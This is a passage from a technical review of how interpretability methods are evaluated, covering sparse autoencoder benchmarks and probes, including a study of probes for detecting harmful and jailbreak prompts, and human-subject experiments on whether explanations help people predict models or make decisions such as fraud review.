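Reconstruction error treats all errors of the same size alike, even if some have no effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how well it predicts the next word. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. The usual score is

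$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, $H_0$ the loss with the layer's activity set to zero, and $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the unaltered model. If these are 3.3, 12.0 and 3.0, the score is $8.7/9.0$, or 97%.

Despite that high score, the loss has risen by 0.3, so the probability of the correct next word has fallen by about a quarter (taking a geometric average). An SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 3.6, would still score 93%.

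The scores are high because zeroing a whole layer leaves the model close to blind guessing, so almost any reconstruction will recover most of the difference in loss. The baseline loss of 12.0 is what a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over about 160,000 words. If the baseline were a much simpler language model with a loss of 5.0, the same SAE would score 85%. With a baseline of 4.0, it would score 70%.

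Like the completeness score for concepts that Yeh and colleagues proposed, loss recovered also compares the model's predictions with the real text instead of with its original predictions. An SAE could make many predictions better and many others worse without changing the average loss. Karvonen and colleagues also use a variant that directly compares the predicted probabilities with and without the SAE, which avoids this problem but still uses the zeroed layer as its baseline.

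### Comparing SAE designs on eight measures

Most new SAE designs are meant to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. SAEBench tests whether such improvements carry over to other things people want from an SAE.

| Measure | What the researchers do | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the reconstruction into the model | Predictions stay almost as good |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict from the description which passages activate it | The predictions are right |
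| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on one, two or five features | The classifier is accurate |
| Feature absorption | Look for words that the main feature for their first letter misses | Few misses |
| RAVEL | Swap features to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in | Other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppress features linked to hazardous biology | The model fails those questions but keeps its other knowledge |
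| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete the features for an unwanted cue from a biased classifier | The classifier uses the intended cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the features for one class | Only that class's classifier gets worse |

For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They delete the SAE features most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

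SAEBench covers over 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Most of the designs differ in how they limit the number of active features. TopK, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest. The Matryoshka design instead uses nested groups of features, from a small first group up to the whole set, and trains each group to reconstruct the activity by itself. The first group has to cover general concepts such as "mammal", which makes it harder for narrower features to absorb them.

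On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the model's activity slightly less well than TopK SAEs at typical levels of sparsity, but they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and interpretability, but it made absorption worse and usually lowered SCR scores, except in the Matryoshka design.

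Reconstruction is still relevant, since the original ReLU design had the worst loss-recovered score and also came last on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. The Matryoshka design's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because a model that small represents concepts such as professions poorly.

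SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other, and its baselines are sometimes weak. In sparse probing, every SAE clearly beat a classifier that used the same number of the layer's raw activations. That classifier was only 65% accurate, though, and someone who wanted a classifier would use all of the layer's activations.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with a baseline linear probe for detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. The linear probe was a simple classifier trained on all the numbers in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, while the SAE probes used only one feature or a few.

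They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples than one that uses every number. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

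The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 SAE features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. This probe could use every number in the list, yet it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than the probe on the original activity, so the SAE had lost or distorted information about harmful intent. This can happen even when the average reconstruction is good. If harmful intent accounts for 0.5% of the squared size of the activity, an SAE can drop it and still reproduce 99.5%. The lender's surrogate lost attribute B in the same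 way.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task could be unsuitable for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification problems, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran their tests on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

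To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. Five standard methods, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the layer's activity directly. The score was the AUC, the ranking measure CHIVE also used, where guessing gives 0.5.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data, then uses it on new examples. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would have overstated their performance. Under the procedure they used, adding an option can make the result worse, since a method may do well on the validation data by luck.

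| Condition | How they tested it | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
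| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

A feature for the phrase "living room" illustrates the last row. In one problem, the probe classified texts by whether they mentioned a living room. The feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the examples people had looked at but too broad.

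Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which words to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. The comparison covered no more than 60 datasets, so the last two figures differ by only a handful of wins. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

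They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Although most had been introduced as improvements in reconstruction, the newer designs did only slightly better at probing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Steering a model's answers

Researchers can also use SAE features to change what a model writes. To steer a model towards cake, for instance, they add the direction of a "cake" feature to the model's activity while it answers an unrelated request. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that SAEs steered models less well than simple alternatives, including asking for the concept in the prompt and using the difference between the model's average activity on text with the concept and on text without it.

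Some of this failure may come from choosing the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help select and label SAE features. On AxBench, these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights for the task. They conclude that the original comparison understated how well SAEs can perform.

This is good evidence that useful directions exist among the features. But it reduces the practical advantage of an SAE, which was supposed to supply labelled concepts without needing examples of each one. Someone who has the examples can train LoRA or compute a difference of averages without an SAE. Performing close to LoRA also doesn't show that SAEs would beat a well-written prompt.

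### Were these the right tasks?

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who worked on SAEBench and on the audit of models with hidden objectives, disputed the DeepMind team's interpretation in a published exchange with them. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe to generalise. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and a failure is weak evidence of whether the SAE found the right concepts.

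This objection is fair for the sparse probe results. SAE features are computed from the model's activity, so they can't contain more information than it does, and a direct probe is hard to beat when there are plenty of labelled examples. But the objection doesn't apply to the probe trained on the reconstruction, which wasn't limited to a few features and still did worse. One of the DeepMind researchers also replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggests a failure to find the right concepts.

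Another participant in the exchange pointed out that the labels reflect a human idea of harm. The model's idea might be slightly different, and an SAE that captured it exactly would then score lower. A better test of an SAE as an explanation would be to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. DeepMind deliberately kept the label "harmful" when a jailbreak worked and the model complied, so its experiment measured how useful the SAE was for monitoring users more than how completely it captured the model.

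Marks thinks SAEs have more to offer when nobody has the data to train a direct probe. In the example of professors and nurses, someone who knows that a classifier relies on gender can remove the gender features without any examples that separate gender from profession. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this problem, which makes him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder ones.

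The other main defence is that SAEs are better at discovering unknown features than at detecting known ones. The 2025 tests contain some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues used SAE probes to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected these differences before comparing the probes. This was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the differences could have misled the linear probe.

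Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the most useful SAE features responded to punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar often disagreed with the labels. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted a quarter of the labels. An earlier check by human speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the language models probably made some errors too.

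In both cases, the researchers later found the same problem with ordinary logistic regression. They conclude that SAEs have no special advantage here, but the comparison favours the baseline because by then they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give one group of people an SAE and another group the standard tools, tell neither what is wrong with the data, and count the problems each finds in the same time. *Pando* came closer to this test, although an AI agent did the searching, and SAE features gave no reliable benefit.

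Smith and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for exploring strange behaviour in models, but have put less effort into improving them. This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, since the probing results don't rule out that SAEs can suggest good hypotheses, even if they aren't the best way to test them.

### Checking scores against known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers have also trained SAEs on artificial activity built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. An SAE can therefore account for most of the variation with mostly wrong features, though these SAEs still left about 29% unexplained.

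The same approach can test the task scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures in SAEBench, which he had helped to create. His artificial data combined 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies, such as "pig" under "mammal". He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data, each with 4,096 features, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to determine whether feature 1,347 is active.

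He measured the true quality of each SAE in two ways. The first matches the SAE's directions with the true ones and averages their similarity. The second checks whether each SAE feature is active at the same times as the true feature it matches best. The table gives the rank correlation between each task score and each measure of quality, so a good task score should have a value near 1 in at least one column.

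| Task score | SAE features used or deleted | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

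Sparse probing scores tracked the directions reasonably well. TPP scores were unrelated to them at the standard setting of ten features. SCR looked acceptable at ten, but when Chanin deleted more features, better SAEs got lower scores. Even at ten, a perfect SAE that he built from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin uses a lenient standard, counting a score as valid if it tracks either kind of quality. On single features, sparse probing tracked only the directions, and almost every SAE was over 99% accurate, so the score barely separated good SAEs from better ones. The results also depend on the artificial data. Across three variants, SCR's correlation with correct directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though some of that spread must be chance because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

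Chance affects scores on real models too. Chanin ran the measures five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Scores barely changed on a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. He calculates that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs is meaningful on this measure when each has been scored once with five features. TPP with 50 deleted features averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083, most of that average, to give a good reason to prefer one of them.

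Chanin also followed four SAEs through training. TPP and SCR with 500 deleted features got worse as training went on, and SCR with ten got worse for two of the four. He takes this as a clear sign that the scores are faulty. This is weaker evidence than the artificial data, because the argument depends on longer training making an SAE better in every way. Training improves reconstruction and sparsity, but absorption shows that an SAE can improve on both while its features become less useful.

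Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR. These were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs came first, so that result is now less secure. The other three still support it, but Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure and had no way to test RAVEL against known features. When he compared four closely related Matryoshka variants, training each three times, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Task scores may be closer to what users care about but still too noisy to guide small improvements.

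Sparse probing, the most reliable task score, tests only half of the SAE, because it depends on when features are active and not on their directions in $W_D$. In another test, Chanin shuffled those directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature was active at the right times but contributed the wrong thing to the reconstruction. The score for sparse probing with five features went from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. Automated interpretability also depends only on when features are active, so a researcher who wants to steer a model or delete a concept could get excellent scores on both it and sparse probing from an SAE whose directions are useless for the purpose.

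## Experiments with people who use explanations

None of the scores described so far measures whether a person can read an explanation and draw the right conclusions from it. Experiments with people usually test whether they do better with the explanation than without it, either at predicting the model's outputs or at their own job, such as catching fraud. The first task measures completeness to the model through a human reader, and the second measures completeness on an end task.

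An explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them with their task. A fraud analyst usually sees the model's score on the screen, so predicting it adds nothing. The analyst needs to know when the score is wrong, and even a perfect understanding of the model may not reveal that. Some users, though, do need to predict the model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how it would change if some detail were different.

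### Running a model by hand

Slack and colleagues tested whether people can do what the lawyer needs. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The models used artificial data with two to five features, so subject knowledge could not help. Participants saw each model in full, the tree as a diagram and the other two as arithmetic worksheets.

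Participants first worked out the model's output for one input. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output, without giving participants blanks for redoing the calculation. The answer was "yes" half the time, and the change altered the answer half the time, so someone who guessed or always assumed the answer would stay the same would get 50% on the second question.

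The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Someone guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The worksheets described the model completely because they contained every number in it. Yet 40% of people got the network's output wrong, and some spent more than half an hour on it. The full printout of ResNet would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

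Slack and colleagues conclude that people could not anticipate how the network would respond to a changed input, because their 54% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. The conclusion depends on a strict correction for 28 statistical tests. Without it, the p-value would be about 0.03 instead of 0.78, so people may have done slightly better than guessing.

The experiment shows how hard it is to use a complete description, but not how much an explanation adds, because no group tried to predict the outputs without seeing the model. People struggled with models that needed more than about 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large, so the networks may have been harder because of either their size or their type.

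### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, is too easy with many explainers, because people see the explanation of the same input they are asked about. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the surrogate's predicted probability, which nearly always reveals the answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case of an explanation that encodes only the predicted class. If a heat map had a red border for one class and a blue border for the other, people would predict the model's output perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

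The researcher therefore has to remove the explanation before the test, or ask about an input other than the one it explains. People also shouldn't have seen the model's outputs for the test inputs, or they could answer from memory. Using new inputs is also the proper way to test completeness as Gilpin and colleagues define it.

People can also do well at predicting a model's output by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. If a model is 90% accurate, someone who always answers correctly will match it 90% of the time. Experimenters can fix this by testing people on equal numbers of inputs that the model gets right and wrong, so that this strategy scores 50%.

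Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined these precautions in tests of five explanation methods. Besides LIME, they used:

- Anchor, which finds a few words or values that almost guarantee the model's prediction;
- a "prototype" method, which shows the most similar typical example;
- a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits that changes the prediction;
- a composite of all four.

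The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with film reviews, others with census records, and a few with both. For the census records, a model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000.

In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

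The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The two middle columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
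| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on the income data and the prototype method's change on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for the prototype method. Even if no explanation helped, 20 comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance, on average. The prototype method also explains its own network, which is built around the prototypes, so its result doesn't show that it can explain an existing black box.

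One failure shows why local explanations are hard to apply to new cases. The model rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor identified that word as the reason. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so the students could learn nothing from it about the new review, which the model rated as negative. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers on this item were right.

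Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, reasoning that everything else stayed the same, but in the forward test students also studied the 16 examples a second time. This might have helped even without explanations, and a group that reread the plain examples would have shown whether it did. The 2,166 responses also came from only 39 sessions spread over ten combinations of method and data, so a few unusually able or careless students could have changed the results.

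### Learning a model's rule from pictures

Colin and colleagues avoided the practice effect by assigning different people to each condition. They recruited 1,150 online workers and kept data from 723 after screening. Participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, predicted its output on seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with fresh pictures. Most groups also saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods while studying, but nobody saw a heat map during the test. Participants could look back at the pictures they had studied, so the test didn't depend on memory.

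One comparison group saw no heat maps, and another saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the picture, made without using the model. The second group controls for the possibility that a heat map of any kind makes people pay closer attention.

In the first of three scenarios, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, as in the planted tests described earlier. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used a standard ImageNet classifier on kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's output, averaged over the three sessions.

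| Heat maps shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, which highlights the broad regions that affect a network's later layers, raised accuracy by about 21 points when the model relied on the background. The best methods for leaves added about 10 points, and none of them helped with foxes. People's experimental condition accounted for 8.9% of the variation in their scores on the dogs and 4.2% on the leaves.

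This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's that heat maps can teach people how a model behaves, since maps unrelated to the model brought little or no benefit. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their results support this only weakly, because people who saw the unrelated maps did slightly better on leaves than people who saw no maps.

Their score for an explanation is people's accuracy with it divided by their accuracy without it, which makes scenarios hard to compare. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the dogs. On the leaves, people were already right about 75% of the time without an explanation, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33. Measuring the share of the possible improvement, as Mayne and colleagues later did for language models, avoids this problem. By that measure, Grad-CAM achieved 54% on the dogs and SmoothGrad about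 40% on the leaves.

Colin and colleagues also compared their results with the methods' scores on the deletion test described earlier. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses deletion scores to choose a heat map for people. But the comparison covers only one measure, six methods and three scenarios, and no method helped in one of those scenarios. Hooker and colleagues' results had already cast doubt on whether deletion scores measure faithfulness.

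The failure on foxes may have a simpler cause. A heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. People can recognise snow when the map highlights the background behind a wolf, but when it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the model responds to shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues supported this explanation by finding that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. They thought of it after seeing the results, though, so they would need to test it on new classes.

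### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Testing how well people predict a model is much easier than testing how well they do real work with its help, so it would be convenient if both tests gave the same answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared them directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed online workers photographs of meals along with a simulated AI system's judgements of whether the fat content exceeded some percentage. The system was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

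In the simplified task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the system's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves.

| What people saw in the real task | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Only the meal | 46% |
| The system's recommendation | 68% |
| The recommendation and an explanation | 74% |

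Explanations therefore added six points to the 22 from the recommendation. But most people who saw explanations would have done about as well by accepting every recommendation, which would have given them 75%.

When the system was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time if the explanations showed pictures of similar meals, but only 48% of the time if they showed ingredients. When the system was right, the two kinds of explanation led to similar results (78% and 81%). The results of the simplified task had not suggested this difference.

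Opinions changed even more. In the simplified task, 62% of people said they would prefer the system that showed similar meals. In the real task, 63% preferred the system that listed ingredients, although they were worse at spotting errors when they used it.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is the effort each task requires. People who have to predict the system must study its explanation, whereas people judging meals can skip it and accept the recommendation. The researchers found some support for this when they asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made people study them more closely, and eight of the 11 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task.

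The title of their paper is slightly stronger than the accuracy results justify. Averaged over all the meals, the two kinds of explanation were equally good in both tasks, so the simplified task predicted the overall result. It did not predict how people would cope with the system's errors, which arguably matters most in practice. Because the researchers wrote the explanations for a simulated system rather than a trained model, the experiment compares ways of presenting reasons and can't show whether a more faithful explanation leads to better decisions.

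### The model's advice and its explanation

If people do better with an explained recommendation than on their own, the recommendation alone may account for the improvement. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out this problem in a well-known study by Lundberg and colleagues. In that study, five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery much better with a model's risk estimates and SHAP explanations than without them. No group saw the estimates alone, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

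In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in earlier experiments. (Gagan Bansal is not the Mohit Bansal who worked with Hase.) In each of the following cases, people who had a model and its explanations did better than people alone, but worse than the model would have done alone.

| Task | People alone | People with the explained model | Model alone |
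|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 75% | 87% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging fat content | 46% | 74% | 75% |

When a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept its advice will improve their decisions, even an explanation with no content. An experiment of this kind can't distinguish an explanation that informs people from one that merely persuades them.

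Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and examples on which people and models were about equally accurate, so that persuading people to follow the model would not be enough to improve their accuracy. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

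On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when the model showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that most favoured its answer. People and models also did better together than either did alone on the other two tasks, but adding explanations was never significantly better than showing only the confidence. Replacing the model's highlights with phrases chosen by one of the researchers didn't help either.

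The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and, on beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. If explanations raised accuracy by two points on the 42 reviews that the model gets right and lowered it by ten points on the eight it gets wrong, the average over all 50 reviews would barely change. If the same people used a model that was right only half the time, the same two effects would lower their average accuracy by four points.

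The exception was book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see the model's mistakes on books and so learned to be suspicious. They also tried explaining only the recommended answer when the model was confident and the two most likely answers when it wasn't. People then agreed less with the model's uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because realising that the model may be wrong doesn't necessarily tell someone the right answer.

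The participants earned five cents for each correct review, with a bonus of up to a dollar for high accuracy, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Professionals have more at stake and more expertise, but they often don't find out for months, if ever, whether a decision was correct. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that explanations help, but it can't show whether they would help a specialist.

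### Fraud analysts at work

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few experiments with professionals doing their usual task. Three fraud analysts reviewed past card payments to an online shop. The experiment used the shop's own fraud model and included only payments for which the model's prediction was uncertain. The analysts first saw the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for collections of decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score.

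Half the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the payments analysts normally review. The last column shows the estimated accuracy at a 15% fraud rate, assuming the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate payments.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision | Estimated accuracy at 15% fraud |
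|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 | 77% |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 | 72% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 | 80% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 | 78% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 | 79% |

Jesus and colleagues stress that the analysts were most accurate with the data alone, and that the score made them faster but less accurate. This difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because they chose a threshold of 10%. They found no significant difference in accuracy between any explainer and the score alone. However, they had planned the samples to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of about nine points, the size they observed for SHAP.

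The last column shows that the ranking depends on the mix of payments. At the usual rate of fraud, data alone would rank below all three explainers instead of above them. Accuracy is a poor measure of what the shop wants, because at that rate an analyst who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, better than any of the conditions, while catching no fraud.

The stages also came in a fixed order, so the analysts had more practice by the time they saw explanations. The practice could have produced some of the apparent improvement over the score alone, though it can't explain why they did worse in the second stage than in the first.

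Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new payments, keeping the real fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 payments. Two new conditions used random and irrelevant explanations, which help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something extra to read.

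They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, which they call percent dollar regret:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{blocked sales}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v \;+\; \sum_{\text{missed frauds}} \alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{legitimate sales}} (1+\lambda)\,v}.$$

Here $v$ is the value of the payment and $\lambda$ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of that value. If an analyst wrongly blocks a sale, the shop loses the sale with probability $\beta$ and the customer with probability $\delta$. A missed fraud costs $\alpha$ times its value, which covers the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The bottom line is what the shop would earn if every decision were right.

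Suppose two analysts each review eight legitimate sales of $100 and two frauds of $300, and let $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$. Perfect decisions would earn $1,600. The first analyst, who blocks three good sales and catches both frauds, is 70% accurate and loses $180, or 11% of the $1,600. The second analyst, whose only mistake is to miss one fraud, is 90% accurate but loses $600, or 38%. Researchers who measured accuracy would recommend whatever helped the second analyst, even though that analyst lost more money.

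Under these conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explainers improved the analysts' performance. They describe this as drastically different from the conclusions of Jesus and colleagues, who they say credited the explainers with a significant increase in accuracy. But that increase was not significant compared with the score alone, so the two experiments disagree less about the value of explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. The second experiment is better evidence because its measure and its mix of payments match the analysts' job.

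Even so, both experiments depend on the same three people. Their thousands of reviews show fairly precisely how these analysts respond, but not how others would, and one of them may have a habit that few colleagues share. The payments were also old, so no customer lost a purchase if an analyst made a mistake. All three explainers listed contributing features, and a different kind of explanation, or one designed for this task, might have done better.

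### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than either kind of test. Liao, Zhang and colleagues object in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that researchers often ask which of two explanations is better without saying what for. An engineer looking for a fault may want every detail of the model's reasoning, while someone who has to decide quickly may prefer a shorter, less complete account.

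Telling people an explanation's purpose would make their answers more meaningful, but their ratings would still mostly measure plausibility, so a high rating doesn't show that the explanation is complete with respect to the model. It also doesn't show that the explanation helped with the task, because people don't know which decisions they would have made without it.

In the experiments above, Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. If ratings measured understanding, students should have predicted the model better after explanations they rated highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in their accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. Any connection between ratings and accuracy is probably weak, though these results don't prove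 that ratings are worthless. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, yet on the income data they improved students' predictions by only 0.3 points.

Similarly, the people judging meals preferred the explanations that left them worse at noticing errors, and Bansal and colleagues' participants preferred explanations written by a person even though these didn't make them more accurate. Ratings can be more informative about things people experience directly. The fraud analysts gave LIME the lowest marks for helping them decide quickly, and they were slowest with it. But of the three explainers, they were least accurate with TreeInterpreter, which they rated most useful, though the differences in accuracy were too small to be reliable.

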